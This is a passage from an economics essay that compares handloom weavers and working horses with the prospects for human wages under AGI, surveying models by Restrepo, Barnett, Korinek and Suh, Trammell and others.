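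In 1806, a handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week, twice as much as a cotton factory worker. The weaver's wage fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 pence by 1830. In 1835, a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds from 1818 to 1825, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

The power loom explains only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame on it. In 1813, when their pay had already been falling for years, Britain had 212,000 handloom weavers and only 2,400 power looms. In 1820, factories still employed only about 11,000 people in weaving. The early fall was probably due in good part to the number of people who had crowded into a well-paid trade that anyone could learn. Power looms then kept pay from recovering. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two of them could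 produce as much as fifteen handloom weavers, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

The weavers were slow to leave their trade. About 240,000 were still weaving in 1831, after their pay had collapsed. The number fell to 135,000 in 1839 and 40,000 in 1850. Some did not want to give up working at home, at their own pace, for the discipline of a factory. But in Lancashire, where most of them lived, there was also little other work. Spinning was already mechanized, and cotton factories did not hire on a large scale until the 1820s. When they did, they preferred women and children, whom they could pay less.

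The weavers' decline may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the time. In 1819, he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor." Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery," to the third edition of his *Principles*, saying that his opinion had changed considerably. In a letter that June he wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, nobody would need workers.

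Acemoglu and Johnson think Ricardo changed his mind in response to events. He had entered Parliament in 1819 and joined a committee on the Poor Laws, the system of local relief for the poor, just as weavers' protests were reaching a peak. This is plausible, but they admit no one has found the moment when he changed his mind. He had also rejected much the same argument when the economist John Barton put it to him in 1817. Joel Mokyr and colleagues read the new chapter more hopefully. They think Ricardo still expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and eventually more demand for workers, which is close to what Allen's model describes.

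### How much the episode can show

Employment in Britain grew even as the weavers lost their livelihoods. Crafts estimates that labor input grew 0.9% a year between 1770 and 1800 and 1.3% a year from 1800 to 1860, and Acemoglu and Johnson find no mass unemployment. New kinds of work also appeared, and the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

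Machines also changed only part of the economy. As late as 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4% of workers. Between 1800 and 1830, steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker. Farming and most services changed little. So Britain in these decades is evidence about machines replacing people in a few trades, and we can't infer from it what would happen if machines replaced people in most trades.

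Allen's account of the recovery does not carry over easily either. In his model wages catch up because new capital needs people to work with it. In the example of the ten workers, the second ten machines restore the wage only because somebody has to tend them. If the machines ran themselves, building more would not help the workers who had lost their jobs. Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗* (2026), an essay by Li Jia and Zhang Dandan on whether Engels' pause will recur, makes a similar point about AI, arguing that the outcome depends a good deal on whether firms use it to assist workers or replace them. Li and Zhang also note that modern capital markets can raise money faster than British mill owners could, so a shortage of capital need not last for decades. But they warn that physical bottlenecks, equipment that quickly loses its value and concentrated ownership could leave the income from capital with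 fewer people.

AI does not add people, but a system that does a person's job for less adds to the supply of labor much as an extra worker would, and it needs no wage to live on. If a tripling of Britain's population could hold wages down for decades, a large number of cheap AI workers might do the same, unless investment in whatever was scarce grew as fast.

The episode is better evidence of how long a loss can last for the people it hits. Total employment was growing, and within a few decades average wages were too, but a handloom weaver who was 20 and earning good money in 1806 was 64 by 1850. Many of the weavers' children did better, because factories, railways and offices were hiring and still needed people for most tasks.

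## Why did working horses disappear, and are people like them?

Unlike the handloom weavers' children, working horses had no other work to move into. Between about 1910 and 1960, engines took over almost everything horses did in the United States, and the number of horses and mules on farms fell by almost nine-tenths. People who expect AI to make human labor worthless often cite this episode, and those who disagree usually start by explaining how people differ from horses.

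### From 27 million animals to 3 million

Demand for horses grew as new machines spread in the nineteenth century. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), note that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced stagecoaches. Growing cities needed horses to pull cabs, carts and omnibuses, so a prediction that working horses would soon disappear would have been wrong throughout this period.

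Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960. The number of horses in cities and other places off the farm declined much sooner, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 0.38 million in 1925. In 1915, farmers grew feed for horses and mules on 93 million acres, roughly a quarter of the cropland they harvested. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres.

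Published figures for the peak differ, mostly because they count different animals. The 26.7 million includes foals too young to work. Animals aged three and over, known as workstock, peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, after the foals of the late 1910s had grown up. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives almost 26 million because its figures start in 1920, when the decline had already begun. All three figures leave out horses in cities. Including them would bring the total for 1918 to about 29 million.

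The table combines Csorba's counts of animals with Olmstead and Rhode's figures for tractors and for 1960.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1960 | about 3 million | 72% (1959) | 97% |

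The decline took forty years partly because early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. The first gasoline tractors were enormous and could plow but not weed between rows of growing crops. The first model that could do both came out in 1924. Rubber tires, which appeared on new tractors in 1932, made them useful for hauling. In 1940, four out of five farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. A few years later most farms no longer needed them, though a farmer in 1940 could reasonably have expected to always use both. By 1954, nearly two-thirds of farms with a tractor had no horses or mules. Csorba found that in 1956 about a third of farms still worked a horse or mule for at least a day, but two-thirds of those did so on fewer than ten days that year.

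### Worth less than their keep

A farmer paid for a horse's feed, shelter and care, and got its work in return. Suppose it cost $120 to rear a colt to working age and $100 a year to keep it after that, and it worked for twelve years. If its work was worth $120 a year, the farmer gained $20 a year, or $240 over the horse's working life, twice the cost of rearing it. If tractors then lowered the value of the work to $105 a year, the lifetime gain would be only $60, and nobody would spend $120 to rear another colt. But a farmer who already had a grown horse would keep using it, because he would still gain $5 a year. If the value fell to $95 a year, keeping even that horse would lose money.

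When horses' work lost value, their numbers fell, at first because breeders produced fewer foals. Breeders' incentives can be measured by the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of rearing one, which is similar to Tobin's q, the ratio economists use to judge whether new equipment is worth buying. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the horse ratio cut the number of foals per horse by about 7 to 9%.

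Prices fell much further than that. After adjusting for inflation, a grown horse in 1925 sold for less than half its 1915 price, though the farm slump after the First World War probably caused some of the drop. In the main breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and male donkeys fell to less than a third of its level ten years earlier. In 1931, the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year that farms needed to maintain their stock. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

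Tractors also made horses cheaper to keep, which slowed their replacement. Land that had grown feed could now grow food for people, so crop prices fell and feed became cheaper. Unwanted horses from places with many tractors competed with horses elsewhere. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had tractors in 1925, but horse prices had already halved since 1920. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses as part payment for tractors and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market.

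Cheap feed could not keep horses in use, because feed was only part of their cost. People on American farms spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944, about 63 hours per animal, and cheaper hay did not reduce that time.

Some farmers kept horses that cost more to keep than they earned. Olmstead and Rhode think affection was one reason so many old horses stayed on farms that had bought tractors. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms. Csorba found that the share was 49% by 1956, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

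### Leontief's warning

The economist Wassily Leontief popularized the comparison between workers and horses in debates about automation. He warned in a 1982 article, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), that human labor might not remain the principal factor of production. He developed the comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015).

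Leontief argued that steam engines took over physical effort but left people to guide the machines, so employers wanted more skilled labor and wages rose. He expected computers to take over the guiding too. He thought a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and he saw no more reason to expect these workers to find other jobs than there had been to expect horses to find other uses after the tractor.

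He also explained why lower pay would not solve the problem. A farmer could put off buying a tractor for a while by feeding his horse fewer oats, but tractors kept getting better, and the horse still needed a minimum amount of food. He thought there was similarly little room to cut wages.

The subsistence wage is the human equivalent of a horse's upkeep. But the farmer who fed a horse also decided whether to keep it, while an employer decides only whether to hire a person at a given wage, and that person has to eat whether or not they are hired.

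Leontief did not conclude that people would share the horses' fate. If horses had been able to vote, he joked, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. A working horse needed three acres of cropland, so feeding 20 million would have taken up to 60 million acres, about a sixth of the country's harvested cropland. That would have been expensive but possible. For people, he proposed shorter working hours and government transfers to make up the lost income.

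Leontief's forecast for jobs has not yet come true. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, quote him predicting as early as 1952 that new industries could not employ everyone who wanted a job. American employment grew for decades afterward. But the number of horses also grew for decades before 1918, so a long run of growing employment is weak evidence that it will continue. Brynjolfsson and McAfee make this point by imagining economists around 1900 who dismiss worries about horses as the "lump of equine labor fallacy", a play on the "lump of labor fallacy", the mistaken belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do.

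### Could people's wages hold up where the horses' value did not?

Horses could pull, carry and turn machinery, and when engines could do those things better, there was little other work for them. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the main difference between horses and people is that people could move into newly created tasks. They find that occupations with more new job titles at the start of a decade grew faster over that decade. US employment grew by 17.5% from 1980 to 2007, and they attribute about half of that to the faster growth of these occupations.

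The history of the tractor gives some support to their argument, because tractors replaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor had cut the work needed on American farms by the equivalent of at least 1.7 million workers, more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Many of those people, or their children, found jobs in towns, which the horses could not do.

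Breeding made horses heavier and stronger in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but it could not prepare them for new kinds of work. People can retrain, but the jobs that new technology creates may not last either. Leontief described a telephone exchange that gradually replaces its 1,500 operators with automatic switchboards, until none are left after five or ten years. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that workers' prospects would get permanently worse if inventing ways to automate work became easier than inventing new tasks for people.

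In *What About The Horses?* (2025), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people would escape the horses' fate even after AGI. One of his three reasons is that AI and people would be imperfect substitutes, meaning that AI would replace people at different rates in different tasks. An AI system might be worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists. Engines, on his account, were about 100 times better than horses at everything, so horses had nothing to specialize in. People could concentrate on the work where they were least far behind AI, and each person would produce more as the number of AI systems grew. Tabarrok concedes that wages could still fall if the things people make became cheap enough.

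The history of the tractor does not fit this argument well. Horses did specialize in the 1920s and 1930s. On many farms, tractors did much of the plowing while horses weeded the rows and hauled loads. Because horses were a poor substitute for an engine, they kept some work for a few more decades, but their price fell anyway, and each improvement to the tractor took away another of their remaining jobs.

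Specializing also does not guarantee that a worker earns enough to live on. Suppose a tractor costs $5 a day to run and plows ten acres, while a horse plows one. Using the horse for that acre saves a tenth of the tractor's day, or 50 cents. If the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it, even though it does useful work. Cheaper tractors would make the horse worth still less. Matthew Barnett and Zvi Mowshowitz, to whom Tabarrok was replying, make much the same point about people. They agree that human labor would keep some value after AGI but think it might be worth less than it costs a person to live, especially if AI also needed the land and energy people depend on.

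Tabarrok's second reason is that people, unlike horses, can use better technology. A farmer can drive a tractor, and farmers still make a living although food has become much cheaper. This is a stronger argument. Between 1910 and 1960, the pulling power available on American farms rose more than fourfold while the harvested area stayed about the same, and the people still farming produced much more. But they gained because a tractor needed a driver. An AI system that could run the whole farm would make the farmer more productive only if the farmer still had something useful to do.

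Tabarrok describes how he could be wrong. In his worst case, robots become as intelligent as people but stay fairly expensive. They replace many workers without making the economy much richer, like the "so-so" automation described earlier.

His third reason concerns spending. When engines made farming and transport cheaper, people spent the savings on things horses could not provide. Tabarrok expects the people who gain from AI to spend much of their new income on goods and services that other people provide. Brynjolfsson and McAfee agree that this could protect workers, but they reject the claim that unlimited wants are enough to guarantee jobs. People travel far more now than they did in 1900, but the extra travel has not created work for horses. Human workers may be protected because customers sometimes want a person to do the job, such as a teacher, coach or therapist.

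Brynjolfsson and McAfee also thought people would keep jobs because machines could not yet match them at common sense, handling objects or coming up with useful new ideas. Their prediction covered "at least the next decade", which ended in 2025. AI systems now do much of the mental work on their list.

Workers can also bargain and strike, which horses could not, but higher pay gives employers more reason to automate. Leontief warned that raising hourly pay to make up for shorter hours would only speed up automation.

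### What people could live on if wages fell too low

The remaining differences between people and horses would do little to keep wages up, but they could keep people alive and even comfortable when their work was worth very little.

The money saved by replacing horses went to farmers and their customers. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that individuals own all the private wealth in capitalist societies, directly or through things like retirement funds. But they also cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. For most people in that half, income from their capital would not replace a lost wage.

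Unlike horses, people whose labor lost its value could still vote for a share of what others own. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the example of Alaska, where a two-to-one majority of voters approved a constitutional amendment creating a fund that pays residents part of the state's oil income. If voting failed, people could also revolt. But both options depend on politics, and a government that no longer needed people's work might find it easier to ignore their votes or put down a revolt.

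The last difference is that farmers and breeders decided how many horses there would be, whereas employers do not decide how many children people have. When the value of horses' work fell, breeders produced fewer foals, and in time few horses were left to feed. If human labor lost its value as quickly as horses' labor did, nearly everyone affected would still be alive and need an income.

By 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses, almost all kept for recreation. These horses live well for as long as their owners are willing to pay for them. People who could not earn a living and owned nothing would also depend on someone else's willingness to pay, unless they had enough political power to insist on an income.

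## What would wages be if machines could do every task?

Tractors could do almost everything that horses did, and farmers stopped keeping horses whose work was worth less than their upkeep. AGI would put people in a similar position, because it could do all their work, given enough compute. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys models of such an economy and concludes that full automation would greatly speed up growth and reduce labor's share of income. But it finds that wages could rise or fall, depending on whether output per worker grows faster than labor's share shrinks.

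### People or compute

In Restrepo's model, either a person or some amount of compute can do any piece of work, and the amount depends on the kind of work. Reproducing an hour of a nurse's record-keeping might take 10 units of compute, while an hour of bathing patients might take 40, because a robot has to do it. Restrepo counts the energy machines use for physical work as compute. If patients preferred a person, he would count that preference as extra compute an AI system needs to do the work.

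Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, meaning that output cannot grow without limit unless the amount or value of this work does too. His examples include providing food, producing energy, delivering goods, scientific research and national defense. Supplementary work can stay at its present level while the rest of the economy grows, and its price will not rise without limit. He suggests handicrafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

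He finds that firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work. Suppose people made all the deliveries and AI systems did everything else. The stock of compute would grow every year but the number of drivers would not, so the economy would soon produce far more goods than the drivers could deliver. Each extra delivery would become more valuable until it was worth more than the compute needed to make it. Firms would then use compute for deliveries too, though some people might go on driving alongside the machines. Supplementary work can stay with people because its value may stop rising before it is worth automating.

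### From a product to a sum

In the simplest case, all work is bottleneck work, and one unit of compute does as much as one person at everything. Let L be the number of workers and Q the number of units of compute. Firms use compute in every task, so the amount of work done in a task is the number of people plus the number of units of compute assigned to it. Across the whole economy, that adds up to Q + L. Who does which task makes no difference to output, and all that matters is spreading the total over the tasks in the best proportions. With constant returns to scale, doubling the work in every task doubles output, so the best mix always yields the same output per unit of work. If that amount is A, then

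Y = A(Q + L)

One more worker or one more unit of compute adds A to output, so in a competitive market each earns A. With L workers and Q units of compute, labor's share of income is L/(Q + L), which tends to zero as compute grows.

Before full automation, workers and machines make each other more productive. In the earlier example, 100 workers and 1,000 machines produced 632 units when machines could do half the tasks. Losing half the workers would have cut output by 29%, and losing all of them would have cut it to zero. Once machines can do every task, the same workers and machines produce 1,100 units, and losing half the workers cuts output by less than 5%. With a million machines, the loss would be 0.005%. This is what Restrepo's title means by saying that people won't be missed.

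When tasks differ in how much compute they need, people earn the most by doing the work that saves the most compute. If a unit of compute produces 50 cents' worth of output wherever firms use it, an hour of the nurse's record-keeping saves 10 units, worth $5, and an hour of bathing patients saves 40 units, worth $20. The nurse therefore bathes patients and earns $20 an hour. In Restrepo's model, a unit of compute still produces 50 cents' worth of output however much compute there is, because firms can always spread new compute over all the tasks. So the nurse's wage stays at $20 an hour while the economy grows without limit.

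The cost of compute also caps wages for supplementary work. If reproducing an hour of a musician's playing would take 200 units of compute, costing $100, firms would automate the work once the musician's pay rose above $100 an hour.

Restrepo uses rough figures to show how small labor's share of income could become. A human brain may perform 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and all the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10^18 as the total for all human brains, but that is the upper estimate for one brain. Eight billion brains would perform at least 8 × 10^25, about 80,000 times Restrepo's figure for today's computers. On these numbers, workers would still receive most income when AGI arrived, and their share would become tiny only after computing power grew enormously. But AI systems may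 need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, in which case labor's share would fall much sooner.

### Comparative advantage

People who expect work to survive AGI often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Ricardo used it to explain trade between countries. By the same principle, an AI system and a person who can each write code and reports could both gain from trade even if the AI is better at both.

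| | Pages of code per hour | Reports per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

Each report the AI system writes takes time it could have used to write 10 pages of code, while each report the person writes takes time they could have used to write only one. If the person writes reports and swaps each one for 5 pages of code, they get 5 pages an hour instead of 1, and the AI system's owner gets each report for 5 pages instead of 10.

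Any price between 1 and 10 pages makes both sides better off. If there are so many AI systems that some have to write reports too, the price settles at 10 pages, the best possible result for the person. The person then earns the value of a tenth of an hour of the AI system's time. This is also Restrepo's wage, the value of the compute that the person saves.

Whether anyone could live on this wage depends on the price of an hour of AI time. The person earns $50 an hour if AI time costs $500 an hour, but only $1 if it costs $10. Comparative advantage holds in both cases, so it implies that people would have something useful to do but not how much they would be paid. The nurse earns $20 an hour because, in Restrepo's model, the price of compute also can't fall below a certain level.

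AI Frontiers gives a more hopeful version of the argument. If machines make shoes cheaply, a shoemaker earns less money, but an hour of shoemaking may still buy more than before because machines have also made other things cheap. On this view, AGI threatens to make people very unequal rather than poor. The argument works for goods that machines can make in any quantity, but less well for housing and food, which need land.

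*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) applies comparative advantage to jobs inside firms that can hire both people and AI systems. In its model, a person can earn more than an AI system that is far better at every task, if the person's comparative advantage in coordinating others is valuable enough. In one simulation, as AI improves, human coordinators keep their jobs by moving from human teams to AI teams, while people whose strength is production leave employment. Wages fall for both groups.

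### Would workers be better off than before?

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. Suppose a thousandth of all workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as people did before. With constant returns to scale, they would produce output worth their old wages there, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their new wages. If their old wages were higher than their new ones, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already uses its workers and compute as productively as it can, so the move can't raise output, and the old wages can't be higher than the new ones.

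The result compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute. In the worked example, the wage was 1 with no machines, 3.16 when machines could do half the tasks, and 1 again when they could do everything. That fits the theorem, because the final wage is no lower than the wage without machines, but a worker who had been earning 3.16 would have lost more than two-thirds of that wage.

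Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this objection in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo. They think it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partly automated economy to full automation, and they cite research finding that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would necessarily receive their marginal product, because the owners of AGI companies might become rich and politically powerful enough to change how the economy divides its income.

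Workers in the zone without AGI would still need tractors, buildings and power lines, and they would have to outbid AGI firms for the money to build them. If robots improved faster than the tools that people use, investors would put their money into robots, and workers would have less equipment and produce less. Wages could then fall well below today's even if nothing in the economy were permanently scarce. This is one reason Trammell and Korinek say wages depend on the direction of technical change.

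Thompson and colleagues also question how quickly compute would grow, which Restrepo takes as given. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018. If chips stop getting cheaper, people may stay in work because replacing them costs too much. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimates that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

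However, they report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Their example of a skill that improves slowly with more compute alone is also out of date. They used ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI system scored 16% in 2025 and the average person 62%. Later systems have scored well above 16%.

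*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes, contrary to Restrepo, that people would be missed if they stopped working. In its model, AI systems working without enough human oversight produce things that look useful but are not, which gradually reduces the economy's capital. People therefore have to decide what AI systems should do, check their work and take legal responsibility for it. The model rejects Restrepo's premise that compute can do all the work, because it assumes that compute cannot do the checking. If AI systems could check each other's work reliably, his conclusion would stand.

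### When land does not grow

A fixed factor is an input, such as land, whose supply can't grow much even when its price is high. Restrepo's basic model has no fixed factors. Matthew Barnett argued at the research group Epoch AI in 2025 that AGI could push wages below subsistence. He treats AGI as a huge increase in the number of workers. If other inputs don't keep up, each worker, human or artificial, has less to work with and adds less to output.

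A small change to the formula shows how this happens. Let T be the amount of land, L the number of people and K the number of machines, each of which does one person's work. Output is

Y = T^β (K + L)^(1−β)

where β is the share of income that landowners receive. The wage is the extra output from one more worker:

w = (1−β) (T/(K + L))^β

The wage therefore depends on the amount of land per worker, counting machines as workers. The table shows the wage as a percentage of its starting level when K + L grows and land stays fixed.

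| Growth in people plus machines | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 100% | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000-fold | 100% | 50% | 13% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 100% | 25% | 1.6% |

If β were 0.1, a thousandfold increase would halve the wage, so someone who could at first afford four times the necessities of life could still afford twice the necessities. If β were 0.3, the wage would fall to an eighth of its starting level and cover only half of them.

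The economy as a whole would be much richer. Suppose people working the land produce 100 units, of which workers receive 90 and landowners 10, so that β is 0.1. If firms then add 999 machines for every person, output rises to about 50,100, of which the machines' owners receive about 45,000, landowners about 5,000 and workers 45. Restrepo points out that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labor. But people who rent their homes would earn half their old wage and face rents 500 times as high.

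Better technology could make up for the scarcity of land. The wage holds steady if productivity, the output from the same people, machines and land, grows at β times the rate of K + L. With K + L growing 20% a year, productivity would have to grow about 2% a year for β = 0.1 and 6% for β = 0.3. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume that it grows 1% a year in the United States without AI. AGI might speed up research enough to reach the required rates. Barnett replies that innovation has limits and that wages would fall once it stopped. But under the formula, wages fall only while the number of machines is still growing, so the outcome depends on whether innovation or the growth in machines stops first.

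Restrepo's higher average wages and Barnett's wage collapse come from different assumptions about β. If β is zero, the wage does not depend on the number of machines. Adding machines is then like adding workers who bring everything they need to work, so each worker produces as much as before. If β is above zero, new machines have to share the same land with existing machines and workers, and the wage falls unless productivity rises fast enough.

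Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if the economy depends on other finite resources, because the people in the zone without AGI would have to compete for them. He expects the damage to be limited, since AGI could also help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues are less sure, noting, for example, that no amount of work can create rare earth minerals.

Owners of natural resources receive only a small share of income today, which favors Restrepo, but the formula holds that share constant. If machines are a poor substitute for land, landowners will take a larger share as machines multiply, and wages will fall faster than in the table. The table also measures wages by how much they buy of goods in general. Farming uses more land than most industries, so food would become relatively more expensive and wages would buy even less of it.

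Something similar happened before industrialization, when land was the most important input and one more worker produced barely enough to live on, according to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a lecture transcript. The extra workers then were people, so hunger limited their number, but it would not limit the number of machines.

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that when automation makes goods cheaper, rents rise if and only if total spending on those goods falls. If software becomes ten times cheaper and people buy only twice as much of it, they have money left over and bid up the price of scarce things like land and energy connections. If they buy twenty times as much, they have less to spend on scarce things. Who gains from higher rents depends on who owns the land.

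### How wages might change over time

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to full automation. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but people must still discover how to automate each task, a discovery can suddenly cut some workers' pay. Workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn a premium, which disappears once machines can do the last of those tasks.

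Korinek and Suh simulate wages year by year, starting from an economy in which machines do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income.

| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
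| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some never | Collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |
| Business as usual with a fixed factor | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Peak after about 10 years; people are no longer scarcer than machines after 25 |

In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5, a loss of almost two-thirds, and then stops growing while output grows 18% a year. The direction of this change is more reliable than its size, because the 0.5 figure assumes that one unit of capital replaces one worker, and no current data show how much machinery it would take to replace a person completely.

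The last row is the most worrying because wages fall even though some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh set the fixed factor's share of income at 10%. As machines multiply, the fixed factor lowers the return on each new one until investors stop adding more. Automation continues, so the same machines can do more and more tasks, and people end up competing with them. In the long run, an hour of work earns no more than the lowest return that investors will accept on a unit of capital.

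Korinek and Suh also find that wages could recover if machines automated research as well as production, because better technology makes everything more productive, including workers. In their simulation, the growth of wages and output accelerates until output becomes infinite soon after year 10, which is impossible in a real economy. They expect fixed factors eventually to slow both production and research, but they do not model this slowdown together with the gains from automated research, so they leave open which effect would be stronger.

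A government could also slow automation. In a version of the 20-year scenario, Korinek and Suh calculate the policy that makes wages grow fastest. Starting in year 14, the government limits automation to a pace at which new capital keeps workers scarce. Wages keep rising instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually loses almost all of the output it could have had.

A working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, covers only the years to 2030 and leaves out advances in robotics. In its extreme scenario, AI does nearly half of today's mental work by 2030. Output is 32% higher and the average wage 9.7% higher than they would have been without AI. Pay is 11.5% lower in office and professional jobs and 34% higher in other jobs. Workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

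The average wage depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. If investors supply any amount at the usual return, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 30% higher than without AI. If they respond only weakly to higher returns, it is 9% lower. This agrees with a result by the economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning that new technology cannot lower the average wage if the return on capital stays at its old level. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the return stays far above its old level because machines can do all the work of making more machines, and the gains go to the machines' owners.

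*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that hard-to-automate tasks would protect wages for long. In its model, AI systems get better at a task by learning from data about it. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the economy shifts toward the work that machines do badly, and the people who do it may earn more at first. But doing more of this work also produces more data about it, so AI systems learn to do it too. If tasks are poor enough substitutes, wages eventually stop growing, whereas without this learning the tasks that are slow to automate would have kept workers scarce and well paid.

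## Would people still pay for work done by people?

An AI system can learn to do a task if it has enough data about it, but customers sometimes want a person to do the work. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs, although the programs play better. Restrepo allows for such preferences by leaving handicrafts, hospitality and other supplementary work to people. If the preference is strong and common enough, people could still earn a living even if machines could do every task. This is the best economic reason to expect people to keep earning wages after AGI, though economists disagree about how strong it is.

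### What would it take for demand for labor to reach zero?

In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) uses accounting to argue that demand for human labor would reach zero only if no spending on anything reached a worker at any point in the supply chain. The price of a cup of coffee, for example, pays the barista, the roaster, the trucker, the farmer and the people who built the truck.

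Labor's share of income therefore depends on how people divide their spending among products and how much of each product's price goes to workers. Albrecht supposes that AI does all the work in 85% of the economy, including software, law, most medicine and most management. The other 15% of spending goes to services such as elder care, classroom teaching, skilled trades and live performance, and at least 30% of that money pays for human labor. Labor's share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%.

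Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the 15% and the 30%, which are both assumptions. With 5% and 20%, the result would be 1%.

A share of 4.5% also does not determine the average wage. If labor's share fell from 60% to that level, the average wage would fall unless output per worker rose more than thirteenfold.

The bound also doesn't determine who would earn the money. The 4.5% could support millions of care workers or make a few entertainers enormously rich. If machines displaced drivers and accountants, many would apply for the care jobs and push down pay, much as former spinners once crowded into handloom weaving. Albrecht's bound is below 5%, and in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that a labor share stuck below that level would have much the same consequences as a share of zero, because nearly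 all income would still go to owners.

### How a mild preference could be enough

Trammell doubts that human services will keep labor's share high, but he also gives the clearest account of how they could. Suppose people enjoy two things, machine-made goods (K) and human services (L), and their satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

The preference for human services is weak. People could live well without them, and machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction. But each extra unit of machine-made goods adds less satisfaction than the one before, and machines can keep making more while the number of workers stays the same.

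In a competitive market, the price of each thing is proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings. If each person consumes one unit of human services, spending divides as follows.

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

In this example, people spend a growing share of their money on human services without coming to like them more. By the last row, they have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend nearly all their money on the only thing still scarce.

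### What people buy as they get richer

Past spending has moved in roughly this direction. Albrecht points out that most American consumer spending went on physical goods in 1929, while about two-thirds now goes on services, which pay a larger share of their revenue to workers.

Spending can shift toward services for two reasons. Goods may have become cheap while services have not, which is the price effect that Baumol described. Or households may want a different mix once they are richer, with more restaurant meals but not much more bread, which is an income effect. The difference matters because a price effect would reverse if AI made services cheap too.

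Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separated income effects from price effects using data on 39 countries since the Second World War and household budgets from the United States and India. In their model, income effects account for over 73% of the predicted movement of workers between sectors. Albrecht and the economist Alex Imas both cite the figure as over 75%. An earlier study by Timo Boppart used a different model and found that the two effects mattered about equally.

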